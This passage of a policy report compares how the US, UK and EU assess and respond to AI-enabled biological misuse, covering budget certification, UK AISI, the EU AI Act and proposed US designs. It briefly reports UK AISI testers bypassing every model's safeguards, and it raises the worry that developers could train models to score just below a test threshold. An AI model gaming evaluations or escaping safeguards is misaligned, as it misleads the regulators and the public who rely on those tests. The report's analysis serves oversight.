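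Certification affects only the money agencies ask for, but the drug office also has some control over money they already have. An agency needs the director's approval before asking Congress to let it shift more than $5 million, or 10% of a programme, to another use. If the director does not answer within 30 days, the request goes ahead, and an agency can appeal a refusal to the president. The director can also use a fund control notice to tell an agency when to spend its drug money and on what. Officials who disobey such a notice can face suspension or dismissal.

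By 1999 the drug office had never issued a fund control notice, and its officials could not recall rejecting a request to shift money. They told GAO that having the power made their recommendations more persuasive. That is plausible, but the officials had an interest in saying so, and agencies may eventually stop worrying about a power that is never used.

The director can transfer up to 3% of one agency's drug money to another, but only if the heads of both agencies agree. The drug office had never done this either, and its officials expected it never would. They thought even proposing a transfer could damage relations with the agencies. The power is nearly useless in a serious dispute, because an agency that objects to losing the money can refuse.

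The intelligence director can move money out of a department without its consent, though he must consult its head and get OMB's approval. The money must go to a higher priority, and the transfer cannot end a purchasing programme. The total he takes from a department in a year must be less than $150 million and less than 5% of its national intelligence funds. The limit is $50 million for a department with $1 billion of these funds and $150 million, or 1.5%, for one with $10 billion, so the largest departments can lose the smallest share. If the department head agrees, these limits no longer apply.

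The intelligence director also controls how OMB releases the money during the year. If a department's finance chief disobeys the director's instructions, the director must report it to the president and Congress within 15 days. These powers are much stronger than the drug office's, but outsiders can't easily judge their effect because much of the intelligence budget is secret. The drug office has a fuller public record, partly because in 2006 Congress ordered GAO to audit it every year.

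Jay Clayton, the intelligence director and one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, has budget powers that cover only intelligence programmes and a few closely related uses. He could use them to pay for more intelligence on who wants biological weapons, but not to buy vaccines or pay for more model testing at CAISI.

The cyber director cannot move other agencies' money, but he can make his advice harder to ignore by issuing it jointly with OMB, which decides how much money each agency can request. He did this in July 2022. The drug office had done the same in June 2010, when it issued budget guidance with OMB and the White House's Domestic Policy Council.

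### What certification cannot show

One objection to certification is that it measures money, which is a poor guide to results. Nobody could have learned from the drug office's certificates whether the spending was saving lives. In February 1998 the office published 94 targets for judging whether its strategy was working, but it developed them separately from the budget. US drug overdose deaths passed 100,000 a year in 2021, after more than three decades in which Congress had expected the office to certify budgets. This does not prove that certification failed, since the spread of fentanyl made the problem far more deadly and deaths might have been even higher without the office.

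Agencies can also report more biodefence spending without doing anything new. Suppose a public health laboratory costs $100 million a year, and its agency counts 20% of this as biodefence. If the agency revises its estimate to 30%, its biodefence budget rises by $10 million, but the laboratory does the same work. For drug programmes, the law requires agencies to document how they calculate such shares. Their inspectors general, or internal watchdogs, also check whether the agencies' claims are "reasonable", according to ONDCP's *FY 2026 Compliance Review Report* (2025). These checks have found errors, such as one agency's lack of a proper way to track money it moved, but they are less useful when several different shares would be reasonable.

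Even a definition chosen in good faith can change the budget total a great deal. In February 2011 the drug office added 18 agencies or programmes to its budget to cover more of the cost of drug use. GAO had also found that Defense's drug budget left out significant operating and overhead costs, so the $809 million that McCaffrey called inadequate in the Pentagon dispute was not the full cost of the department's drug work.

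A coordinator who does not have to pay for an increase also has little reason to ask whether the money would be better spent elsewhere. In 2011 officials at three of the six agencies GAO reviewed said that the drug office set priorities without suggesting what to cut to pay for them. The June 2010 guidance had told the agencies to find the cuts themselves. This makes some sense, because an agency knows its own programmes best, but it leaves the agency with the hardest choice while the coordinator takes credit for the new priority.

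Certification also requires a strategy to judge budgets against. The drug office issued no national strategy in 2017 or 2018, so it could not certify budgets as the law required, GAO later reported. Delays also caused trouble in 2010, when the strategy came out three months after the legal deadline and the funding guidance followed in June. Three of the six agencies considered the guidance too late, and some had completed their internal budgets before they learned what the drug office wanted.

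Reviewing agency budgets needs a permanent staff. The Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP) had 65 employees and an operating budget of $18.4 million in 2018, after both had fallen every year since 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service. ONDCP requested 72 staff and $21.8 million for 2027 (ONDCP, 2026).

### Lessons for biosecurity

Early access to budgets seems to matter, because it gave the drug office time to negotiate with HHS before OMB made its decisions. The U.S. Code's *Review of adequacy of nuclear weapons budget* similarly requires the energy secretary to send the proposed nuclear weapons budget to a review council before it goes to OMB. Naming a sum also helps. McCaffrey's first letter to Defense named programmes but no amounts, and Defense added no money. Once he asked for $141 million, the gap between the two sides was clear, and OMB could settle on a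 figure in between.

The support of OMB and the president appears to matter most. Even a certified budget can shrink without that support, as SAMHSA's did. A coordinator who has their support may be able to get an agency extra money for work it would otherwise refuse, instead of relying on threats, as in the earlier Energy Department example.

Budget review would be slow compared with AI development. The drug office published the strategy behind the 1999 budgets in February 1997, and the money became available 20 months later, in October 1998. AI companies would release several generations of models in that time. Certification could still help with needs that change slowly, such as laboratory staff or vaccine stocks, but a coordinator would need money on hand, or the power to move funds, to respond to a surprising test result.

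The evidence is thin because only the drug office has a detailed public record, and the most useful part of it covers one budget year and a single refusal. The office also had the advantage of rising budgets. Total drug control spending grew from $16 billion in 1998 to $17.9 billion in 1999, so agencies could often add a programme without cutting another. A biosecurity coordinator might have to work with shrinking budgets.

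Biosecurity budgets would also be harder to review. The drug office could start from DEA's whole budget because all of DEA's work concerns drugs, but in 2020 four agencies had no separate budget line for biodefence. Budget powers would not let a coordinator require a company to hand over an AI model or screen a DNA order. The drug office's record is evidence that agencies will sometimes change their budget requests under such powers, but it offers little evidence that the changes a biosecurity office won would make an attack less likely.

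## How the United Kingdom and the European Union divide the work

The British government assigns each major risk to a department, which has to prepare for it and answer to Parliament for the result. The European Union (EU) has instead put legal duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. Neither relies much on a coordinator who reviews other bodies' budgets.

### Lead departments and the Cabinet Office

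Under the UK's lead-department system, the department that handles a subject in normal times also leads emergency planning for it. The health department leads on pandemics, for example, and the Home Office on terrorism. The top civil servant in each department answers personally to Parliament for its spending. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, brings departments together and can take a dispute to ministers, but most of the money and staff belong to the departments.

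This works best when a risk falls mainly within one department's subject, but AI-enabled biological misuse spans several. The science department oversees AI, the Home Office deals with terrorism, the Ministry of Defence runs the laboratory at Porton Down, and health officials would have to treat the victims.

The public inquiry into COVID-19 recommended in July 2024 that the government abolish the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole country, and put the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. The government has since promised the Cabinet Office a greater role in such emergencies, according to its latest progress report on biosecurity, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026). Departments still lead most of the work.

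### Scoring likelihood and impact

The government compares risks in a classified assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. For each risk, officials and outside experts describe a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version they consider plausible enough to plan for. They score its impact from 1 to 5, taking account of deaths, economic losses, damage to essential services and other harms. They also score its likelihood:

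| Score | Chance that the scenario happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

These chances cover five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only two for deliberate attacks. Analysts estimate the likelihood of an attack from the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets. A good evaluation of an AI model helps analysts assess capability.

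The scores are useful for comparing a biological attack with a flood, but they are too coarse to show how much AI has changed the risk. If AI tripled the chance of an attack from 0.3% to 0.9%, the score would stay at 2, while a rise from 0.9% to 1.1% would increase it to 3. The 2023 register also treated AI as a chronic, or long-term, risk and did not score it alongside sudden emergencies. AI's contribution to a biological attack would therefore change a score only if it moved an existing attack scenario into a higher band.

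The COVID-19 inquiry criticised the reliance on a single worst-case scenario for each risk and asked for a wider range of scenarios. A wider range would help in assessing AI-enabled misuse, because a beginner copying a known method and an expert designing something new require different defences.

### The 2023 strategy and its owners

The UK government's *2018 UK Biological Security Strategy* listed departments' responsibilities, but in December 2020 Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy found that nobody was clearly leading on biological security as a whole. A year later the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported that the government had entered the pandemic without detailed plans for shielding vulnerable people, supporting jobs or dealing with disruption to schools.

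The UK's 2023 biological security strategy, which replaced an earlier one, aims to make the country resilient to a range of biological threats by 2030. It has 15 outcomes, each with at least one named owner. The Cabinet Office owns the Biothreats Radar, a tool that combines data on outbreaks and that 14 departments and agencies now use. The Ministry of Defence owns microbial forensics, which traces where a pathogen came from. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) owns responsible innovation, which includes screening DNA orders. A counter-proliferation unit is responsible for preventing biological weapons.

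None of the 15 outcomes is specifically about AI. A finding that a chatbot helps would-be attackers would concern both DSIT and the counter-proliferation unit, and each could reasonably expect the other to deal with it.

Departments report their progress to a central database twice a year. Directors general, who rank just below the heads of departments, meet every quarter to discuss that progress. The government wants these meetings to ensure that departments' priorities account for risks from new technology. Someone could therefore raise a worrying test result at one of these meetings within three months, but the directors general would still have to agree on who should respond.

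The strategy has lasted longer than the US coordination team of 2018 did. Conservative ministers wrote it, and the Labour government adopted it in October 2024. Labour ministers said in a statement (Parallel Parliament, 2024) that the strategy now had a lead minister, a responsible senior official and a dedicated team in the Cabinet Office. No statute requires any of this, so the strategy survived because ministers of both parties wanted to keep it.

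### What the progress reports show

The UK government has published two progress reports on its biological security strategy, in 2025 and July 2026. The US analyst Al Mauroni considers the strategy better than the American ones of 2018 and 2022. He writes in *The UK Has a Solid Biological Security Strategy* that the US government is "remarkably bad" at publishing reports that compare what it planned with what it did.

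The British reports have their own weakness because the government assesses its own work, some of which is secret. In July 2026 it reported progress on all 15 outcomes and said it was on track to meet every medium-term commitment by 2028. But a programme that identifies lung infections by their genetic material had reached 18 sites, when the government had promised to expand it from 10 hospital trusts to as many as 30. The government had also surveyed users and suppliers to find out how many followed its DNA screening guidance, but the report did not give the result.

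Outside reviewers have mostly supported the strategy but worried about how well the government would carry it out. When the first progress report went to Parliament, King's College London's *Two years on, Britain's Biological Security Strategy makes strides* argued that the test was whether the government would match its ambition with investment. The Council on Strategic Risks had called in 2023 for "sustained attention on implementation", and Christopher East returned to the subject in a stocktake for the council in 2026. According to an extract in Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*, East sees the strategy as an implicit form of deterrence by denial, which means discouraging attackers by making success unlikely. Such deterrence depends on working defences, so slow delivery would weaken it as well as the response to an attack.

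The UK government has announced more than £1.83 billion for a network of national biosecurity centres, most of it for large laboratories run by particular departments. It has allocated less than 1% as much, £15 million, to fill gaps between departments. This money comes from the Integrated Security Fund, a shared fund for national security. The Cabinet Office has put up to £2 million of the fund into a competition to develop new defences, according to UK Defence Innovation's *Defending against biological threats*. The shared fund lets the Cabinet Office pay for small projects that no department would start, but it could not pay for a new national programme.

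### Where UK AISI's evaluations enter

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology (DSIT). It began as the AI Safety Institute and took its current name in February 2025, when ministers told it to concentrate on serious security risks, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. It works with the defence laboratory and the national security community, according to DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It tests companies' models by agreement, as CAISI does in the US.

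In its first trends report, in December 2025, UK AISI said that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for one difficult virology task with AI as with the internet alone. But Hong and colleagues found a much smaller effect in the laboratory.

UK AISI also tests whether companies' safeguards work. Its experts bypassed the safeguards on every system they tested, but doing so was becoming harder. They needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

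The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that evaluations were not yet a practical way to judge the risk from biological design tools. It recommended that DSIT and UK AISI regularly review the scientific literature and consult experts instead. This would be cheaper than testing hundreds of tools and could identify the few worth testing.

No department has to act on UK AISI's findings. The government says its next trends report "will help inform policy development". Because UK AISI sits inside the department that leads on responsible innovation, its findings should at least reach the right officials quickly. But those officials have few binding rules to enforce. The UK's 2024 guidance on DNA screening is voluntary, and in July 2026 the government was still deciding whether to put it into law. It also planned to explore legislation on the risks of AI-enabled biology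 "as soon as parliamentary time allows".

A month later, The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported that ministers were considering a law to make laboratories check their customers and report suspicious orders. They were also discussing whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and universities that hold large genetic datasets. A British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons, so it can pass laws more easily than a US president can. The delay therefore comes more from ministers' priorities, or their doubts about the right rules, than from a lack of power.

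### The AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab as part of a package of about £600 million for AI and security. The lab will use frontier models to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. Ministers called it the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organisation in the government's announcement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reposted and Engadget quoted in *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*.

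The government will contribute £100 million. OpenAI has committed £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that builds AI models for biology, will help with research. Another £65 million of public money will pay for surveillance and medical countermeasures against priority pathogens, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

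Two-thirds of the lab's headline £300 million is therefore not cash. The lab cannot use model credits to pay virologists, or use one company's credits on a rival's model. The credits could still be valuable if its research needs a lot of computing, but they may cost the companies well below their face value.

The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation, unlike the national biosecurity centres, which the government owns and runs. Reid, in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*, sees a pattern in the government's AI strategy of setting up institutions outside existing departments. Independence should help the lab recruit quickly and pay well. But the 2023 strategy depends on each outcome having an owner in government, and the lab is not on any owner's list. Ministers could deal with this by attaching conditions to the lab's funding.

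The lab's first tasks are defensive, and the government has not asked it to judge how dangerous AI models are. That remains the job of UK AISI, which will get an extra £120 million, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. Keeping these jobs separate makes sense because a lab that tested its supporters' models would have to consider how a critical report might affect its supply of credits, even if the companies made no threats.

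Some dependence remains even with separate bodies. The lab's scientists will use the models every day and may be the first to notice when one becomes unusually good at something dangerous. They should be able to tell UK AISI without the company's permission, but the government has not said whether the agreements allow this. Ministers may also find it harder to regulate companies that supply a prominent national laboratory. The people involved already overlap somewhat, since Matt Clifford, who welcomed the lab on Anthropic's behalf, used to advise the prime minister on AI.

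The arrangement is defensible because only a few companies make frontier models, and a laboratory that refused to work with them would have to use weaker tools. The dependence would be less worrying if the government published the terms and itself paid for enough access to continue essential work if a company withdrew.

### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states. Its strictest rules for developers cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add models below that threshold, including after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching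 the threshold or of learning that it will.

The developer then has to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply.

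Signatories to the code must always assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The code covers models that make it much easier for malicious people to obtain or use such weapons, or that greatly increase the harm they could do. A signatory sets levels of risk in advance, tests the model against them, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must normally also involve independent evaluators. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable and reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

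Developers still choose their own thresholds, as they do in the US, but an official with legal powers now reads the result. Estimating the likelihood of an attack is the larger problem, because developers have little idea how many people want to carry one out.

Most biological design tools fall outside these rules because they are not general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines use the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, as a criterion, and a model trained only on proteins cannot do this. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. Screening would control the production of dangerous designs but not the tools used to create them.

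### What the Commission can demand since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on developers. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access, including to source code if necessary. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

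No US or British official has powers over frontier models comparable to the European Commission's. But the Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk only if it has evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out a serious danger, and it is unclear whether the same evidence would justify an order. A developer could challenge an order in court.

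Testing a model well takes money and specialists. In 2025 the Commission's AI Office invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, in six lots, one covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. That is a small sum for checking companies that spend billions, so the Commission will probably rely heavily on what developers tell it.

### Intelligence and health stay with member states

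The EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. No government has to share information if it believes this would harm its essential security interests. The EU has a small intelligence centre, but it works mainly from assessments that national services choose to provide. So although the AI Office can order an American company to open its model for testing, it cannot make the French or Polish intelligence service say whether anyone is planning an attack.

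Member states also run their own health systems. The Commission's health emergency authority, HERA, can help them buy countermeasures together, and the EU's disease control centre assesses outbreaks. But the AI Act does not require either body to respond when the AI Office finds that a model has made biological attacks easier. The 27 national governments would each have to decide whether to buy more drugs or prepare more hospital beds, and they might decide differently.

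### Mandate, money, information and compulsion

The table compares the three systems' powers to assess and respond to biological risk from AI.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate | Mostly presidential orders for AI; statutes for countermeasures | A strategy with named owners but no statute behind it | A binding law on developers |
| Money | Little for CAISI; billions for countermeasures | Much more for UK AISI; departments hold most of the rest | Little for testing; member states pay for most health measures |
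| Information | Its own intelligence; models by agreement | Its own intelligence; models by agreement | Models by legal right; intelligence only if member states share it |
| Power over developers | No general power to demand a model for testing | No general power to demand a model for testing | Can demand access and changes, withdraw models and impose fines |

If a new chatbot sharply increased the number of people who could misuse biology, American and British testers would probably be better placed than the Commission to recognise the danger, because they can work with intelligence officers. The testers could only ask the developer to add safeguards, whereas the Commission could require them but might not know enough about real attackers to judge how urgent the matter was.

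A single regulator's action could still protect people elsewhere. If the Commission required better safeguards, a developer might add them to the model everywhere, since maintaining two versions costs money. Or the developer might keep the model out of Europe and sell it unchanged in other countries.

The three could make up for some of each other's weaknesses by sharing evidence. The UK and the EU have already held technical discussions on responsible innovation in biology, including DNA screening, and are exploring ways to exchange more information on health threats. UK AISI could give the Commission test results without revealing intelligence, if its agreements with developers allowed it. But companies that cooperate with UK AISI voluntarily may become more cautious if the results can lead to a fine from the Commission.

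## Proposed designs and how they compare

Most US reform proposals would strengthen one part of the process. Some would give the White House more influence over agencies' budgets, while others would give testers more money or more power over AI companies. Few deal with what happens after a test, when one official has a worrying result and another controls the response.

### A stronger White House office

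*Protecting Americans from Biological Threats*, published in February 2026, proposes an Office of Biopreparedness inside the White House's National Security Council. The office would combine agencies' biodefence investments into one plan for Congress and review the country's medical countermeasures every year. The proposal came from a bipartisan working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and its lead author was Friedrichs, who led OPPR under Biden.

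The Office of Biopreparedness would not assess AI models itself. Friedrichs wanted a revived biological unit under the Director of National Intelligence to assess changing risks every year, including those from AI. The White House science office, OSTP, would work with AI companies on safety practices. The Office of Biopreparedness would therefore rely on OSTP to learn about new models, and the plan has no clear way to make a company hand over a model.

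The office would have "budget integration authority" like that of the intelligence director. The director's budget powers rest on a statute, though, and a president acting alone could give the new office only a weaker and less durable version. Friedrichs has good reason to focus on money. He notes that every administration since 1996 has published a biodefence plan, but Congress has never fully funded one and no administration has fully carried one out.

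The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants to put someone more senior in charge, a deputy national security adviser for biodefence supervised by the vice president, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. A vice president could settle a dispute between two departments more easily than a White House director could. The commission also wants an integrated budget, which its *Budget Reform for Biodefense* presents as a way to get more from government spending. Its *Congressional Hearing Handbook* (2024) asked House and Senate committees to hold hearings on who should lead biodefence at the White House.

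Staffing may matter more than where such an office is placed in government. The Atlantic Council pointed out that the Trump administration had moved pandemic preparedness into the National Security Council, which handles the rest of biodefence. That could have improved coordination, but the administration also cut the staff doing the work.

### The National Biotechnology Coordination Office

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to advise it, recommends a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the Executive Office of the President. The National Biotechnology Initiative Act (S. 1387 and H.R. 2756) would establish the office, which would align policy, funding and research priorities across agencies including HHS, Energy and Defense, and report to Congress on progress and risks.

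Its main purpose would be to keep the United States ahead in biotechnology. Its staff would probably hear early about new biological design tools, because they would work with the companies and universities that build them. But they would have no special knowledge of who might misuse the tools, and Congress would judge their work largely by how well the industry was doing.

### A better-funded tester or a new regulator

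The simplest proposal is to give CAISI enough money to do its job. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISI lead tests of the most advanced biological design tools as well as chatbots, with help from the TRAINS Taskforce and its counterparts abroad. The case for testing design tools is that many safeguards still depend on lists of pathogens and toxins, and a tool might design something that is on no list. US regulators' main list had only 63 entries. More money would let CAISI test more models, but CAISI still could not require developers to cooperate or agencies to respond.

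Sherwood-Randall and colleagues would go much further by having Congress create a regulator that could decide which models to cover, set risk thresholds, test the models and fine developers that broke the rules. It could also regulate smaller models trained on biological data, which a rule based on computing power would miss. If Congress did not want a new agency, they would give these powers to CAISI.

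The plan would also improve the evidence. Developers, cloud companies and some research institutions would have to report dangerous capabilities, malicious use and failed safeguards. A "fusion cell" inside CAISI would bring AI specialists together with staff from the intelligence agencies and the health, defence and energy departments, so that experts on the models and on the attackers could work together every day.

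The plan is less clear about coordination within government. Besides the regulator, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose an office for biological data and an HHS team to coordinate disease monitoring. Homeland Security, Defense and HHS would share responsibility for protecting the biotechnology industry. Each proposal is reasonable, but together they would create more bodies to coordinate. The plan calls for White House leadership but does not specify who would settle a dispute between, for example, the regulator and HHS.

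### Shared warning signs

No single safeguard can prevent AI-enabled attacks, according to RAND (2026), where Steph Guerra led work on a strategy with nine measures:

- Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools.
- One expands the screening of customers and of products that could help someone make a weapon.
- Three aim to deter attacks through early warning, tracing attacks to their source and responding quickly to outbreaks.
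- Two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warning signs.

The most distinctive idea in the strategy summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* is to combine warning signs that look harmless on their own. An AI company, a DNA supplier and an equipment seller might each notice something slightly odd about the same customer, but none would have enough reason to act. Spotting the pattern requires a central system for sharing information, according to the summary.

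A simple calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose one customer in a million is dangerous, and each warning sign is 20 times as common among dangerous customers as among others. After one sign, the chance that a customer is dangerous is only about 1 in 50,000. After three independent signs, it is about 1 in 125. That is worth a closer look, but almost all the people investigators checked would still be innocent. The system would therefore need strict privacy rules and enough staff to clear people quickly.

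### Triggers agreed before a crisis

Panjabi supports his case for triggers with an example from 2023, when he was the top biosecurity official at the White House. H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village, and the national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. Panjabi advised him to wait because his team had already agreed to treat sustained transmission between people as the sign of a real emergency, and data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unexpected rise in cases.

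Panjabi argues that a trigger can prevent both complacency and overreaction. He proposes three for AI and biology, each with a response.

| Trigger | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement | Independent experts test models before release |
| Someone orders a worrying AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory | Design tools mark their outputs so that others can trace them |
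| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | The government expands screening by DNA suppliers, remote-access laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesizers |

The triggers are useful because they concern what people can do in the physical world, not just whether a chatbot answered a dangerous question. But the government would need some of the responses in place before a trigger is met. For example, a DNA supplier may not be able to tell that AI generated a sequence if design tools don't already mark their outputs. Panjabi also doesn't name the official who would have to act or set a date.

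Officials could also disagree about whether the small and uncertain benefit that Hong and colleagues found counts as "substantially" reducing the need for experience.

Governments could reduce the problem by requiring a lower probability of danger for cheap responses than for expensive ones. If a response costs C and would be worth B if the danger is real, it is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above C ÷ B. Suppose the danger is that a model at least doubles a beginner's chance of success. A follow-up trial that costs 1 and would be worth 10 is worthwhile above 10%, while a large purchase of drugs that costs 40 and would be worth 100 is worthwhile only above 40%. Hong and colleagues' range implies a probability of 13%, so the government would run the trial but not yet buy the drugs.

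### Objections to fixed triggers

Triggers can go out of date, because a threshold written for chatbots may not suit AI agents that run experiments. Developers could also learn what the test measures and train a model to score just below the threshold. And once a threshold exists, officials may treat anything below it as safe.

False alarms are another risk. BioWatch, the US air-monitoring system, often reacted to naturally occurring microbes, and the Federation of American Scientists noted that these errors undermined trust in it. Officials who had responded to several false alarms about AI might ignore a real warning.

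Supporters of triggers can answer most of these objections by treating a trigger as a minimum. Crossing it would require officials to hold a review, but they could also hold one at any other time. Each trigger could expire after a year unless experts renewed it, and testers could keep some of their questions secret. Setting triggers in advance would also spare officials from having to decide what counts as dangerous while a company is waiting to release its model.

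### Bills that would require assessments

Several members of Congress have introduced bills that would make assessments compulsory. The table gives examples from the list that Sherwood-Randall and colleagues compiled in July 2026. None of these bills had reached a markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

| Bill | What it would require | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
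| Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act (H.R. 1736) | Homeland Security assesses terrorists' use of generative AI every year, including for biological weapons | Uncertain, because the list may place it in the wrong Congress |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | The Energy Department evaluates frontier models before deployment | Introduced |
| Engineering Biology Readiness Act (S. 4363) | Agencies analyse the risks of engineering biology and recommend changes to laws and funding | Introduced |
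| AI and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act (H.R. 4704) | The government assesses whether AI could help people misuse biology | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act (S. 5616) | A Commerce office reviews frontier models and can block their deployment | Lapsed in January 2025 |

A government needs an annual assessment to track slow changes, such as a growing number of people looking for help with weapons, and an evaluation of each model before deployment to detect sudden jumps in ability. None of the summaries of these bills mentions requiring other agencies to respond to the findings.

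Another bill would set up regular independent evaluations, according to Mehr News' *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, which is based on reports by Reuters and Politico. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their work. The department could then ask a judge to halt the model but could not halt it on its own.

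The judge would be a useful check on political pressure. But the government could stop a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or injury to more than 50 people. A finding that a chatbot doubles beginners' chances of success in the laboratory would probably not meet that standard, because nobody could show that an attack was imminent.

A bill introduced in Congress in September 2026 would give Homeland Security 45 days to develop and carry out a plan for protecting biotechnology as critical infrastructure. The department would later have to evaluate what remained unprotected, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*. A similar follow-up evaluation could work for findings about AI.

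Pressure for legislation has grown. In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal urged congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). This was probably S. 2938, which they both sponsored. Senator Chris Van Hollen later said that Congress should have a "day-one plan" for AI safety and called bioweapons an urgent matter (CBS News, *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action*). But any bill still pending in January 2027 will lapse.

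### The proposals side by side

None of the main proposals appears to set a deadline for agencies to respond to a finding about AI. The first table compares who would assess the risk, who would decide what to do, and what funding they would have.

| Proposal | Who assesses | Who decides | Deadline for a response | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House biopreparedness office | A biological intelligence unit | The office, if the president supports it | Yearly reviews, but none for a single finding | Influence over a combined budget |
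| Deputy adviser under the vice president | Existing agencies | The adviser and the vice president | Whatever they set | A unified budget |
| National Biotechnology Coordination Office | Existing agencies | Unclear for misuse | None for agencies' replies | Helps align agencies' funding |
| Well-funded CAISI | CAISI and TRAINS | Nobody new | None | A larger CAISI budget |
| Harvard's regulator | The regulator, with outside experts | The regulator, for developers only | Short ones for companies' incident reports | New funding from Congress |
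| RAND's layered strategy | Those who run the shared warning system | Many bodies | Depends on the measure | New investment in each measure |
| Panjabi's triggers | Independent evaluators | Officials, in advance | Set by events, not dates | Not settled |

The second table covers access to evidence, independence, and whether the design would last under a new president.

| Proposal | Access to models | Access to intelligence | Independence | Survival |
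| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House biopreparedness office | Weak | Strong | Low, because its staff serve the president | Weak without a statute |
| Deputy adviser under the vice president | Weak | Strong | Low | Weak without a statute |
| National Biotechnology Coordination Office | Through contacts in industry | Moderate | Low, with a duty to promote the industry | Better, if its bill passes |
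| Well-funded CAISI | By agreement | Through TRAINS | Moderate, but under the commerce secretary | Better, if Congress puts it into law |
| Harvard's regulator | By law | Through the fusion cell | Higher, with audited tests | Strong |
| RAND's layered strategy | Partly through companies' monitoring | Partly through shared warnings | Mixed | Mixed, because many bodies take part |
| Panjabi's triggers | Needs a right to test | Needs help from agencies | Higher, with outside evaluators | Weak unless Congress adopts them |

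Harvard's proposed regulator would have the best access to models, while the White House office would be better placed to influence agencies' funding. The two would work well together, but combining them would require at least one major law and a president who wanted to use it.

A statute would help either one survive, though perhaps less than supporters hope. Coller argues in *We Aren’t Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats* that only a statute would keep a permanent programme for rapid countermeasures running through several administrations. But OPPR's statute did not keep it staffed in 2025. A statute would be stronger if it also required the president to fill the main posts and gave the office its own funding.

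### A finding that passes through every step

A hypothetical design could combine the best parts of these proposals. In this example, officials have agreed that a model crosses the threshold if there is at least a 50% probability that it doubles a beginner's chance of success in the laboratory. In a new trial with harmless substitutes, researchers estimate that a model makes beginners 2.3 times as likely to succeed, with a range from 1.3 to 4.1. This implies about a 68% probability that the model at least doubles their chance, so it crosses the threshold.

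On day 21, CAISI, HHS, the FBI and the intelligence agencies write a joint assessment. Most conclude with moderate confidence that the model has increased the risk. The FBI disagrees because it has seen no suspects who lack only laboratory skills. The assessment includes this dissent and says what evidence might change the FBI's mind, such as a rise in suspicious DNA orders.

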